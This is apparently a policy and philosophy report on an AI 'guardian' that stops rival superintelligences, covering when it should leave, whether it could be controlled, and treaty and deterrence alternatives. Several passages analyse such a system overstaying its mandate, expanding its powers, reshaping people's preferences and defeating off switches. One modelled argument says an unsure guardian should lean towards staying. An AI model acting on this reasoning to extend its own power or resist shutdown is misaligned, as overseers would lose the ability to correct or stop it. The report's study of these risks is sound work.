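A guardian unsure whether to leave has the same reason to wait another year as extrapolated humanity would, because it can still leave later but cannot undo a fatal departure. Human rulers could make a similar argument. Forethought asks why anyone who has held power for a short time should not hold it a little longer, since power helps them protect whatever they value. Giving it up might even seem reckless, because a fascist regime could take over later.

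Short extensions can add up to permanent rule, a process Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty more. A guardian could follow this path without any ambition. Each extension would give it time to improve its monitoring, which would make the next extension safer. Meanwhile, people would get further out of practice, which would make leaving more dangerous.

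### When would it be right to leave?

An illustrative model made for this report, with invented numbers, shows how these reasons affect the date. In the model, h is the chance that a rival causes a catastrophe in any one year after the guardian leaves. If h stays the same, Dewey's formula gives the chance of surviving T years as (1 − h)ᵀ. Over a century, that chance is about 37 per cent if h is 1 per cent, and about 90 per cent if h is 0.1 per cent.

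Now suppose that h starts at 5 per cent and falls continuously at a rate of 5 per cent a year, whether or not the guardian is there, because defences are improving. After t years, h is 5 per cent × e^(−0.05t). Suppose also that the guardian adds a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, since its aims might drift or someone might capture it. As long as h is above 0.1 per cent, another year of protection prevents more danger than it causes. The guardian should leave when the two risks are equal, after ln(5 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 0.05, or about 78 years.

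The calculation so far counts only catastrophes. Suppose people also think the loss of freedom from a year under a guardian is as bad as a further 0.9 per cent risk of catastrophe. Each year the guardian stays is then as bad as a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, and it should leave after about 32 years rather than 78. If it leaves then, the chance that a rival will ever cause a catastrophe afterwards is about 18 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if it leaves in year 78. People who agree on every fact about AI could therefore disagree by almost half a century about when the guardian should leave.

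Other assumptions change the date as well:

| Assumption | Exit if only catastrophe counts | Exit if lost freedom counts too |
|---|---|---|
| h falls by 5 per cent a year | 78 years | 32 years |
| The guardian thinks h is ten times its true value | 124 years | 78 years |
| h falls only while the guardian protects people | 154 years | 109 years |
| h stops falling at 0.2 per cent | Never | 32 years |

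The third case could arise if people could do safe research only under the guardian's protection. h would then stay at the level it had reached when the guardian left, so a longer stay would also make every later year safer. The dates in that row minimise the total loss over the first thousand years. The last case is a permanently vulnerable world, where a guardian that counts only catastrophes stays for ever, even though the yearly danger after it left would be only one in five hundred. If the price of building a rival fell faster than defences improved, h would rise, and a guardian with a good reason to stay in the first year would have a stronger reason every year after that.

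The risk from the guardian itself has the opposite effect. If improving itself doubles that risk to 0.2 per cent a year, the 78 years become 64.

The model also helps explain why a guardian might overstay without anyone having a strong case against it. If the right term is 78 years, staying ten years too long lowers humanity's chance of survival by only about 0.2 percentage points. Staying fifty years too long lowers it by about 3 points, while leaving fifty years too early lowers it by about 14. A guardian that is unsure when to leave should therefore lean towards staying, and each new doubt will delay its departure further.

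### A date fixed in advance

The simplest remedy is to set the departure date in advance, as Goertzel did with his 200 years, so that the guardian doesn't make the decision. A deadline would prevent one-year extensions and give people a reason to practise governing before the guardian left. If its makers used the methods in *AGI and Lock-in* to build the date into its goals, the guardian might have no reason to change it.

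The makers would have to choose the guardian's end date at the start, when they knew least. With the model's original numbers, the best possible term gives humanity a 91 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 82 per cent for a 200-year term and 54 per cent for a ten-year term. A term that is far too long does less harm than one that is far too short, so cautious makers would probably choose a very long one. People living under it might reasonably feel that their great-grandparents had no right to make that choice for them.

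If the end date is public, rivals also know how long to hide. If the last years of the term went badly, almost everyone would want an extension. The guardian could again stay a little longer if the rules allowed one, but otherwise it would have to leave even when everyone could see a rival coming.

### An outside judge

Someone other than the guardian could instead decide whether it stays. Bostrom suggests that a surveillance system could need permission from several independent parties to operate, and that each official could see only the information they need. A guardian under a similar rule could continue only if, say, five separate bodies renewed its mandate every year.

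The risk of losing protection depends heavily on how many of the five bodies must agree to keep it. Suppose each body wrongly refuses once in fifty years. If all five must agree, protection will end by mistake about once a decade, and a rival would need to bribe or threaten only one of them. If three are enough, protection should end by mistake less than once in ten thousand years. But that figure assumes the bodies make mistakes independently. If they all get their evidence from the guardian, they may be wrong at the same time.

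Judges would therefore need their own inspectors and instruments, and would have to start developing them early in the guardian's tenure. Even then, the guardian could probably persuade them of almost anything. It would help if the mandate lapsed each year unless the judges renewed it, because they would at least have to explain why the guardian should stay, although fear of a rival would be an easy reason to give.

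The original version of the guardian could also act as a judge, as Finnveden and his co-authors propose for constitutions. It would notice if its successor had quietly dropped the promise to leave, but it would be less good at noticing an error in the promise because it would have made the same mistake.

### A gradual handover

The guardian could also leave in stages. It might first let human inspectors search one region while it watched, stepping in only when they missed something, and then hand over other regions as the inspectors improved. This would address the loss of skill and provide evidence, beyond the guardian's own opinion, of whether humans were ready.

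The guardian could, for example, hide harmless imitation projects and count how many the inspectors found. The inspectors would have to find about 300 in a row for people to be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than one in a hundred, and about 3,000 in a row for one in a thousand. The imitations would have to be as well hidden as real rival projects, and the guardian would have to design them without making them too easy or impossibly hard to find.

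Patient rivals would do nothing until the guardian had completely gone, so the inspectors would face the hardest cases only when it could no longer help them. The final stage would still be a risk, though a smaller one than leaving all at once.

If a staged handover succeeded, human officials would be operating the guardian's surveillance system themselves, with all the temptations that the guardian was supposed not to have. Bostrom quotes a warning by Julian Sanchez that a surveillance system is hard to dismantle once it exists and would be a powerful tool in the wrong hands.

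### A duty to make itself unnecessary

A more ambitious remedy is to give the guardian the task of bringing about its own exit condition. It would have to look for ways to align AI, develop defences that people could understand and repair, and train the institutions that would replace it. This would counter the temptation to merely ban research. People could also judge the guardian by its progress, and ask for an explanation if it had made none in thirty years.

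The outcome would depend on how the guardian's makers defined its goal. If the goal were only a low chance of anyone building a successful rival, the guardian could reach it by permanently wrecking the chip industry or keeping people ignorant of computing. In Bostrom's terms, technological regress closes a vulnerability as well as protection does. The guardian could also change what people want. Forethought expects that advanced technology will let those in power choose the preferences of new AI systems and probably of children too, and notes that rulers don't need to watch citizens who they know will never rebel. A guardian could safely leave a population once it had ensured that nobody there would ever want to build anything it disliked.

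The duty would therefore have to rule out these shortcuts and require that people remain free to do AI research and able to change their minds about it. That makes the exit condition harder to meet, because it would require defences that work even when many people know how to build a superintelligence and a few of them want to misuse it.

Such defences may not be possible. Bostrom allows that destroying could remain easier than protecting even after people have invented everything they can. A guardian with a duty to leave could then spend ten thousand years trying in good faith to build them and still fail.

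## Since 2023: whether people are free under a guardian they need

In the exit model, the right date for a guardian to leave depends heavily on how much people mind living under one. Some philosophers think people should mind a great deal, even if the guardian never gives an order. Their reasons come from the republican tradition in political thought, which goes back to ancient Rome. Philip Pettit sets out its modern version in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*. He equates freedom with non-domination, which means that nobody else has the power to interfere in your choices at will.

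In a review of Pettit's book *Just Freedom*, Shand (2014) illustrates the idea with a horse given free rein. The horse goes wherever it likes, but the rider is still in the saddle and can tighten the reins at any time.

Many people share the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that you are free if nobody interferes with you. Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could shut any of them. You can walk through whichever you like, but only because the doorkeeper lets you. Berlin argued that freedom must not depend on what you happen to want, because prisoners cannot free themselves by learning to enjoy prison. Pettit thinks it must not depend on what anyone else wants either.

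The Romans therefore considered a slave unfree even if the master was kind. A modern employer who can dismiss people for their political opinions has a similar power over them, even if the employer never uses it. Pettit adds that some of these masters may wish they didn't have the power. An aligned guardian that would gladly leave is in the same position.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counts more than force as interference, including removing an option, attaching a penalty to it and misleading someone about it. He calls a power "arbitrary" if nobody checks it, however well its holder behaves. People who live under such a power without knowing it are less free than they think, so Tegmark's "protector god", which helps people in secret, would not make them any freer by hiding.

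### Sparrow's argument against friendly superintelligence

Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applied Pettit's account to AI. He began with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, that if people were lucky, computers might "decide to keep us as pets". Researchers who worry about this usually try to make the AI friendly, so that it cares about people's interests. Sparrow objected that people would still be in the position of pets under a friendly AI.

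Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, breaks the argument into steps, which amount to this:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere in people's choices at will dominates them, even if it never does so.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in people's choices at will.
5. People should therefore not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

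Sparrow concluded that anyone who thinks AI research might produce a superintelligence has strong reason to want that research stopped.

Sparrow defended the fourth step against three objections. The simplest is that a friendly system would interfere only when doing so was good for people. He answered that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator.

A better-designed superintelligence might ask people what they wanted and then do it. Sparrow thought this would meet only half of what freedom requires. A government has to give citizens reasons for what it does, but citizens must also be able to stop it if the reasons don't convince them. Their last resort is to overthrow it, which nobody could do to a superintelligence.

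The hardest objection for Sparrow is that engineers might build a system that could never want to act against people. He accepted that this might preserve human freedom, and that it pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits. But he doubted that anyone could constrain a superintelligence in this way, or that a system so constrained would count as an agent. It might also have a mistaken idea of people's interests that nobody could then correct. Luck gives a good answer to the point about agency, which is that most people could not form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun and are still agents.

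If the limit were real and permanent, it would be odd to say that people lived at the system's mercy. But they would need to know that it was real. With present methods they could only predict what the system will want, roughly as a pet can with its owner.

Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", under which people are free if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Sparrow expected people living under a superintelligence's cameras to fail this test. They would try to please it, as dogs and cats try to please their owners, and struggle to make plans while worrying about how it might respond. Even a guardian with one narrow duty could have this effect on some people. A computer science student choosing a thesis topic would have to guess how close to the forbidden subject the guardian would let anyone get.

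### Dropping the reins is not enough

On this view, holding power unused, the mildest degree of stepping back, makes people no freer, because a guardian that stops intervening could start again whenever it chose. If it hands its power to another AI system, people are subject to that system instead. They would become free only if the power were lost altogether, and the threat from rivals is the reason for keeping it.

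Niko Kolodny, another political philosopher, objects mainly to subordination, which means ranking below another person. As Pettit explains Kolodny's view, a stronger party can end someone's subordination by refusing to use or endorse its power over them, although the domination continues. Kolodny also thinks that only individual human beings can subordinate anyone. An AI guardian would therefore not subordinate people, though he allows that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable for other reasons.

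Pettit's reply uses Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law and customs of their time give Torvald power over Nora. If subordination were the whole problem, the law could stay as it was, provided Torvald had only goodwill towards her. Most people now would want to change the law. But Nora would lose nothing she needs if Torvald lost his power, whereas people who removed a guardian's power would also lose the protection it gives them.

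Sparrow's remedy is never to build a superintelligence. That would spare people both the guardian and the rivals if every country stopped, perhaps under a treaty, but if only the more scrupulous developers stopped, somebody else's superintelligence would dominate people. Sparrow allowed that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, as long as they recognised this as a threat and not a promise. Needing a guardian against rivals is an obvious candidate for such a circumstance.

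### Would people be free after it left?

If the guardian shuts down and a rival later takes over, people are free only briefly before they have a new master, probably a much worse one.

But they may have been free in between. Pettit denies that people are dominated merely because a powerful group could form. He thinks this possibility should worry them only to the extent that it is probable. On his account, the engineers in the warehouse dominate nobody until their machine works.

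Strangely, this means that someone who cared only about the number of years people live without a superintelligent master would send the guardian away immediately, unless a delay would make the later period of freedom longer. People have no such years under a guardian they cannot control. After it leaves, they would have an average of 100 if the chance of a rival taking over is 1 per cent a year, or 20 if it is 5 per cent.

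Pettit need not accept this, because he thinks free people need reliable safeguards, and a century of luck isn't one. The line between having a power and being able to acquire it is also hard to draw here, because a state with a finished design, enough chips and a month's work left to do can already frighten its neighbours.

The guardian and the rival might be equally able to interfere, but the guardian would leave nearly every choice alone, while the rival might kill everybody. Non-domination does not capture this difference well, because it concerns what a master can do, regardless of what the master is likely to do. Pettit accepts that actual interference matters when two regimes are equally good or bad by republican standards. That would be enough to prefer a well-behaved guardian to a hostile rival, but only as a tie-breaker, even though the difference could be whether people live or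 die.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales more usefully distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people. He defines domination as illegitimate power over someone, incapacitation as the loss of the ability to build a good life (for example by finding food, shelter and friends), and disenfranchisement as humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. He was writing about AI systems that do not care whether people flourish, but the distinctions also help to compare a guardian with what might follow it.

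| Situation | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guardian only blocks rivals | Yes, unless people control it | Slight | Partial, because it decides which minds may exist |
| The guardian has left and no rival exists yet | None by a superintelligence | None | None |
| A misaligned rival has won | Yes | Severe if the rival wants all available resources | Nearly complete |
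| A small group commands the rival that has won | Yes | As severe as the group chooses | None for humanity as a species, but nearly complete for everyone outside the group |

Bales notes that an AI system could protect itself from human threats by keeping people away from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. This need not make people's daily lives much worse. An aligned guardian could probably work the same way. It would affect civilisation more than daily life, since it might limit how far people could extend their own minds or travel into space, as Tegmark's Gatekeeper might.

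Bales takes no position on Sparrow's argument. But he counts power over people as domination only if it is illegitimate, which raises a doubt about Sparrow's third step. His example of legitimate power is an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has the players' consent and uses the power to help them. A guardian might have people's consent too, at least at first. But unlike the players, people could not leave, and those born later would never have chosen to be under the guardian's power.

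### A power that people control

Republicans do not think people would be freer without a state. Pettit distinguishes private domination, by other people or by companies, from public domination, by the state. Laws reduce private domination, since without them the strong could do as they liked to the weak. But a state able to protect its citizens is probably strong enough to dominate them, so they also need protection from the state. Pettit's solution is for citizens to share control of the state equally. It then still interferes with them through taxes and criminal law, but not at will.

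If people could control a guardian in this way, it would be more like a police force than a master, and Sparrow's fourth step would be false. Pettit discusses three powers that citizens must take away from a state, and each would be a problem with a guardian.

A state must not be able to trap people inside its borders, but a guardian would, in a sense, have to keep everyone within its reach, because a colony beyond it could build a rival. Pettit excuses existing states for the fact that everyone has to live under one, since no agent created that system or keeps it going. That excuse would not apply to the makers of a guardian, because they would have created the system everyone had to live under.

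A state must also be unable to single people out. A guardian could meet this condition quite well if it held everyone to one public rule, that nobody may build a superintelligence. Tegmark's Gatekeeper, which might secretly erase researchers' work, would do badly. Under Pettit's "tough-luck test", people who lose from a decision must have reason to think they were unlucky, and not the victims of a hostile will. A scientist whose files have vanished cannot tell whether she was unlucky or targeted. A public notice and a hearing before an independent court would help, although the hearing might reveal how to build the forbidden system.

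Finally, a state must not be free to choose whatever laws it likes. Citizens limit this power by electing their representatives, and by challenging decisions in court, in the press and on the streets. People under a guardian would need ways to replace the guardian or change how it rules that work even if it thinks the people are making a mistake.

### Can people control something much cleverer than they are?

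In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost (2026) considers a superintelligence restricted about as tightly as anyone could ask. It has one limited job, such as watching for threats to human existence or checking that states obey a treaty. Governments keep every other power. They can suspend, replace or dissolve the system, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that it sincerely tries to do its job.

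The arrangement still fails four of Rost's six tests, for reasons that would remain however carefully people built it. Two of the failures are that the system's powers tend to grow and that too much depends on a single machine, and better institutions might fix these. The other two concern legitimacy and non-domination. Resolving them would require new political theory, because existing theories assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, which Rost calls the assumption of cognitive comparability.

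Legislators know less about monetary policy than a central bank does, but they can see whether prices are rising, hire their own economists, question the bank's governor and appoint someone else. These checks work even if the bank's reasoning is obscure. With a superintelligence, every check depends on the overseers' ability to judge its work for themselves, so all the checks fail once they lose that ability.

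Better tools for reading an AI's internal workings would not necessarily restore it. Rost separates reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that people could not follow even if they saw all of it. If a guardian is useful because it can think in ways people cannot, people will probably be unable to follow some of its reasoning.

Its powers could also grow without any plot. Legislators impressed by its record may vote to give it more work. In an emergency, it may exceed its mandate, succeed, and receive permission afterwards. The limits of its job are also vague, since stopping rivals could involve the electricity supply, university teaching or the banking system. Even if each extension were democratic, people could end up with a government they never decided to create.

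Rost compares the arrangement with the Roman dictatorship. In an emergency, the Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority for up to six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took the post, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. The system worked while dictators were only somewhat more powerful than their fellow citizens, cared about their good opinion and had reason to fear the consequences of staying. A superintelligence might also give up its power promptly, but nobody could force it to do so.

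Rost acknowledges the objection that a ruler far cleverer than its subjects was bound to fail these tests, because they come from democratic theory. Rost replies that human institutions get mixed results on the same tests, with central banks doing fairly well. This answers the objection, but the tests may still require more understanding than people need for control. For example, passengers can make a bus driver stop without knowing how the engine works.

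Control of that sort requires that people can judge the guardian's results and can stop it. Rost suggests limiting a superintelligent authority to areas where people can judge it by results. But a guardian's main result is that no rival exists, and people could hardly check this without doing much of the guardian's job themselves.

If an off switch works only because the guardian lets it, people still depend on the guardian's goodwill. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a study of how human power to override an AI affects its incentives, makes the republican point about power that lies idle: "what matters is whose work the idleness is". A switch would make people free if the guardian could not defeat it. But a guardian strong enough to stop every rival could probably defeat most switches, so its restraint would usually be its own choice.

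The same paper points out that people could also dominate the AI, since a human veto that anyone may use at any time, for any reason, is itself arbitrary power over it. If an AI can be wronged by domination, people who controlled their guardian completely would be dominating it. *The Veto Variable* leaves this question open. Limits on the veto might be fairer to the guardian but would also make the guardian harder to stop.

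### Luck's reply: some domination may be worth having

Luck asks how bad it is to be dominated by a guardian people need but cannot control, and compares a friendly superintelligence with God. Even a perfectly good God could interfere in people's lives without their permission, and nobody could overthrow God or face God as an equal. If Sparrow is right, people should hope that God does not exist, and many people who admire republican ideas of freedom would not want to accept that conclusion.

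Luck agrees with Sparrow that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but rejects the first premise, that people should want to be free, at least if this means completely free. Humanity might use a friendly superintelligence to live in endless luxury, become corrupt and fearful, and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. A system that could never act against people's interests would have to let them do it, while one that could overrule them would prevent the atrocity. Luck thinks the second system is clearly better, and that people should want to be "optimally free", with as much freedom as they can have while something can still stop them for the right reasons.

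The example fits a guardian well, because a guardian would also overrule some people to prevent a catastrophe. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some unchecked power over their children because removing all of it would damage care and intimacy. Luck claims only that domination is sometimes acceptable, not that adults need a parent.

The comparison with God is less helpful when people have to decide whether to switch a machine on. Luck's argument treats God as good by definition, but engineers would have to judge whether a guardian is good, and they might be mistaken. Luck accepts this difficulty and is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of master.

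Luck's view would also give a guardian a reason to leave. A guardian that wants people to have as much freedom as possible should give up any power it no longer needs. If people could handle rivals themselves, its power would restrict their freedom needlessly. But the same view would allow it to stay for as long as rivals remained dangerous, even if that were for ever.

### When people hold the reins

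A guardian that obeys human operators changes the problem, because the operators then hold its power over everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many ways of making powerful AI safer also make it easier to abuse. A misaligned system might take over by itself, while an aligned one lets the people it serves take over and leaves anyone whose wishes it ignores unprotected. A would-be dictator needs the system to be somewhat aligned for it to carry out a plan at all.

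They distinguish static alignment, in which the system's goals match its operators' goals now but do not change when theirs do, from dynamic alignment, in which the system keeps following its operators as they change their minds. If a guardian's goals are fixed and include resisting misuse, its operators cannot easily turn it against everyone else, but they also cannot stop it if the goals turn out to be wrong. If it accepts every correction, they can stop it, but they can also use it against their political opponents.

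The operators then face the guardian's dilemma themselves. Suppose they are decent people who want to give up their power, and another country's project is two years behind. If they delete the guardian, that project may soon hold the power they gave up. If they keep it, they dominate everyone on Earth, including the other project's staff, who cannot tell whether the operators are decent or are tyrants trying to gain time. The operators may promise never to use the guardian except against rivals, but Sparrow's argument applies to them as much as to a machine. Kolodny would object too, since the operators, unlike an AI, are people to whom others can be subordinate.

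They also benefit from the power they are supposed to give up, so the danger from rivals would give them a convenient excuse to keep it, even when the danger was real. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that if several people can each command such a system, any one of them could try to subjugate the rest. For example, if each of ten operators had a 1 per cent chance a year of trying this, somebody would try after about ten years on average. If several operators had to agree to every order, an attempt would be much less likely, but together they would still be everyone else's masters.

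Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that, in principle, a system that served everyone whose interests count morally would remove the conflict between alignment and misuse. In practice, though, whoever had access to the system could use the same training methods to give it narrower loyalties. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have more hope for measures that reduce both misalignment and misuse, such as slowing the race between developers and requiring outsiders to assess a system before anyone deploys it.

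Human operators do have one advantage over an independent guardian, in that their minds are comparable to everyone else's. Courts, voters and journalists can understand their motives and catch them lying, at least when the operators speak without the system's help, so Pettit's methods for controlling a state could work on them. But people would have to put those controls in place before the guardian became strong enough to protect its operators from the police.

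## Since 2022: protection by states, treaties and many AI systems instead of one guardian

A guardian with human operators gives them unchecked power over everyone else, and one without operators may never give up its power. In June 2022, shortly after arguing against planning a pivotal act, Andrew Critch proposed that many institutions do the guardian's job together, which might avoid both problems. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he accepted that humanity had to make some large change of course to be safe from AI. He also agreed with Yudkowsky that no weak, harmless use of AI could keep everyone else from building a dangerous system. He saw the need for such a forceful change as a reason not to leave it to a single laboratory or AI system.

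Critch's example is an "AI immune system". People would make the whole internet much harder to hack, including satellites and household devices. They would also set up a network of emitters that could use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed all this on the world, it would be a pivotal act. If one company designed the emitters, various states installed them and others secured the software, Critch would call it a "pivotal process".

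He admitted that so many actors would find it hard to coordinate, and he did not predict success. But the world would change piece by piece, and without much of the fear and distrust he expected a planned pivotal act to cause.

Someone would still have to find the rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence countries would face if they refused to allow it. He suspected the plan sounded less frightening than his own example of burning everyone's AI chips only because it was vaguer.

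Other commenters discussed whether a rogue AI could hack the immune system. One knew of control systems that are effectively impossible to hack because they run unchangeable code, accept few inputs and use several processors that check one another. Such a design might protect an emitter's trigger. But another pointed out that software able to recognise a rogue AI would need frequent updates and data from many unsafe computers, which would give an intruder many ways in. The AI would need to silence the alarm only until it had disabled the emitters or moved to computers they could not reach. The first commenter also wondered how often the system would fire at harmless computers, and what it would do about a suspected rogue AI in Russia or China.

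Much depends on who can order the emitters to fire. If each state controls only the emitters on its own territory, a rival needs just one state that is slow or unwilling to use them. If any state can fire at targets in any other, each has a weapon against the rest. If all states must agree before firing, they jointly hold a guardian's power, and a single refusal can protect a rival. So a pivotal process can spread power widely while people build the system and still concentrate it once the system works.

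### A halt led by the United States and China

A treaty could take effect earlier, before any superintelligence existed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, describe how one might work in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted the advance of AI until it was safe to continue, perhaps for decades. People could keep using existing AI systems, and developers could still make safe products for particular jobs, such as self-driving cars.

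The main limit is on the total number of calculations in a training run. The coalition would ban any run above 10²⁴ calculations, a one followed by 24 zeros. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval and supervision, while smaller ones would need neither. These limits are strict even by 2025 standards. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the 10²⁴ limit, and training gpt-oss-120B took about five times, both models from that year.

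Inspectors would enforce the limits mainly by monitoring chips, because the largest training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised ones. The coalition would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, surprise inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, a hidden set of sixteen would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

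That delay would shrink as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the bottom of Barnett's range. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run small enough to need no approval could match what a run at the upper limit achieves today. A single invention could also cause a sudden jump. They cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the necessary calculations by a factor of 7.2.

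The coalition would therefore also ban some research. Scher and colleagues think such a ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Officials would interview them, gather intelligence and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest someone had done forbidden research.

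An executive council, initially the United States and China, would run the agreement. Its members would first use diplomacy and sanctions against anyone who broke the rules, but could go further to disrupt a dangerous project. The coalition would have to reach every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only those two countries stopped, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

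The agreement could fail if a country stayed outside it or ran a secret project. Even leaders who only suspected such a project might abandon the agreement and race to build a superintelligence first. A country that left would still have its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if the world dismantled its AI chips and chip factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others much longer to respond. They chose to let people keep the chips so that everyone could keep using current AI.

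Supporters of the halt want it to end when the danger does. The conditions for ending it might include years of success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods would work on a superintelligence, strong protection against misuse, and a cautious project under worldwide supervision. These conditions are more detailed than those in most guardian proposals. But like a guardian's ban on research, the halt could block the experiments researchers need to meet them, and so last far longer than its supporters intend.

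A coalition able to stop every superintelligence project would be powerful, and most countries would have no seat on its council at first. Officials could use its lists of chips and researchers against political opponents. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they think the present course is worse. A private company that built an aligned superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of it. Because the coalition's inspectors and diplomats would be human, voters and courts could judge them more easily than a superintelligent guardian.

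Governments could begin with national rules. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes legal limits on computing power, enforced partly by security features inside the chips. Developers would be strictly liable for harm from systems that combined high autonomy, broad abilities and high intelligence, while less dangerous systems would face lighter rules. International agreements would follow. The limits would cover the computing power used to run AI as well as to train it. That could matter if the halt came too late, because a limit on training alone would not restrict a dangerous model that already exists.

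### Why not build the superintelligence first?

*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, a 2026 essay, argues against building an aligned superintelligence first and then pausing. One reason for that order is that an aligned superintelligence could enforce a halt much better than human inspectors. The essay is about the problems that would remain even if developers knew how to align AI, such as dictatorship, moral mistakes and the treatment of animals and AI systems.

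The essay distinguishes a superintelligence with fixed values from one that accepts correction, much as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung separate static from dynamic alignment. People would have to settle the moral questions before switching on a superintelligence with fixed values. With one that accepted correction, they could take their time and ask for its help, but they would first need institutions that could stop anyone from misusing it. According to the essay, some design might avoid both problems, but any such design looks very far off.

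A guardian could have fixed values or accept correction, and both designs make it harder for it to step back. If its values are fixed, people must write the correct rules for its departure before it starts. If it accepts correction, its controllers can cancel its departure. A pause before building a guardian would give people time to work on these problems without having to trust one in the meantime.

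One commenter on the essay agreed with slowing down but would wait until AI could greatly speed up work on the remaining problems. A pause at that point would be more productive but also riskier, because the same AI may be able to speed up AI research too. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous, so anyone planning to stop at the last moment could easily stop too late.

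According to the essay, countries might not be able to agree on a pause at all, but a pause would probably be easier than solving every other problem in a short time. That comparison slightly overstates the case for a pause, which only postpones the problems and has to last until somebody solves them.

### What governments had adopted by December 2026

No government has adopted anything close to this halt. The main American measure is a voluntary, one-page accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*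 that the United States would continue to let the industry regulate itself.

In December the companies agreed on deadlines. By the end of 2026, each is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The pledges could help outsiders notice a dangerous project inside one of the six companies, but they do not limit how powerful an AI system anyone may build.

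Supporters of a ban are also lobbying Congress. A commenter on the essay about pausing described joining more than fifty others who planned to visit senators' offices on the same day to ask for a global agreement against superintelligence. Congress has not passed a ban.

Some binding laws already exist. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That is ten times the upper limit in the proposed halt, but the Act does not prohibit such training. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws could make companies more careful, but neither bans building a superintelligence.

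### Deterrence by sabotage

States that cannot agree on a treaty might still stop one another by force or the threat of it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think something like it already exists. A state that tried to build a superintelligence would threaten the others whether it kept control of the system or lost it. The others would therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expected this would not start.

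The sabotage could escalate in stages. Spies would first find out what a project was doing. Insiders or hackers could then secretly damage its training data, so that the finished AI performed poorly and nobody knew why. If that failed, states could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its project by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and others could sabotage the site in the meantime.

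States would most need to detect projects in which AI systems do AI research without people. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. States would also have to tell such a project apart from a data centre that only answers customers' questions. They could allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report whether a site is breaking the rules without revealing its secrets.

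According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and to sabotage it. States can improve both abilities, but they can also lose them, because AI may make computers harder to hack and spies easier to catch. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if secret sabotage stopped working, deterrence would depend on threats to fire missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

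Such threats may also be hard to believe. Rendall and colleagues find it difficult to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Without evidence, leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. If a rival's AI were obviously improving itself rapidly, leaders might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. States would then become more willing to attack as attacking became more dangerous and they had less time to check whether they were right.

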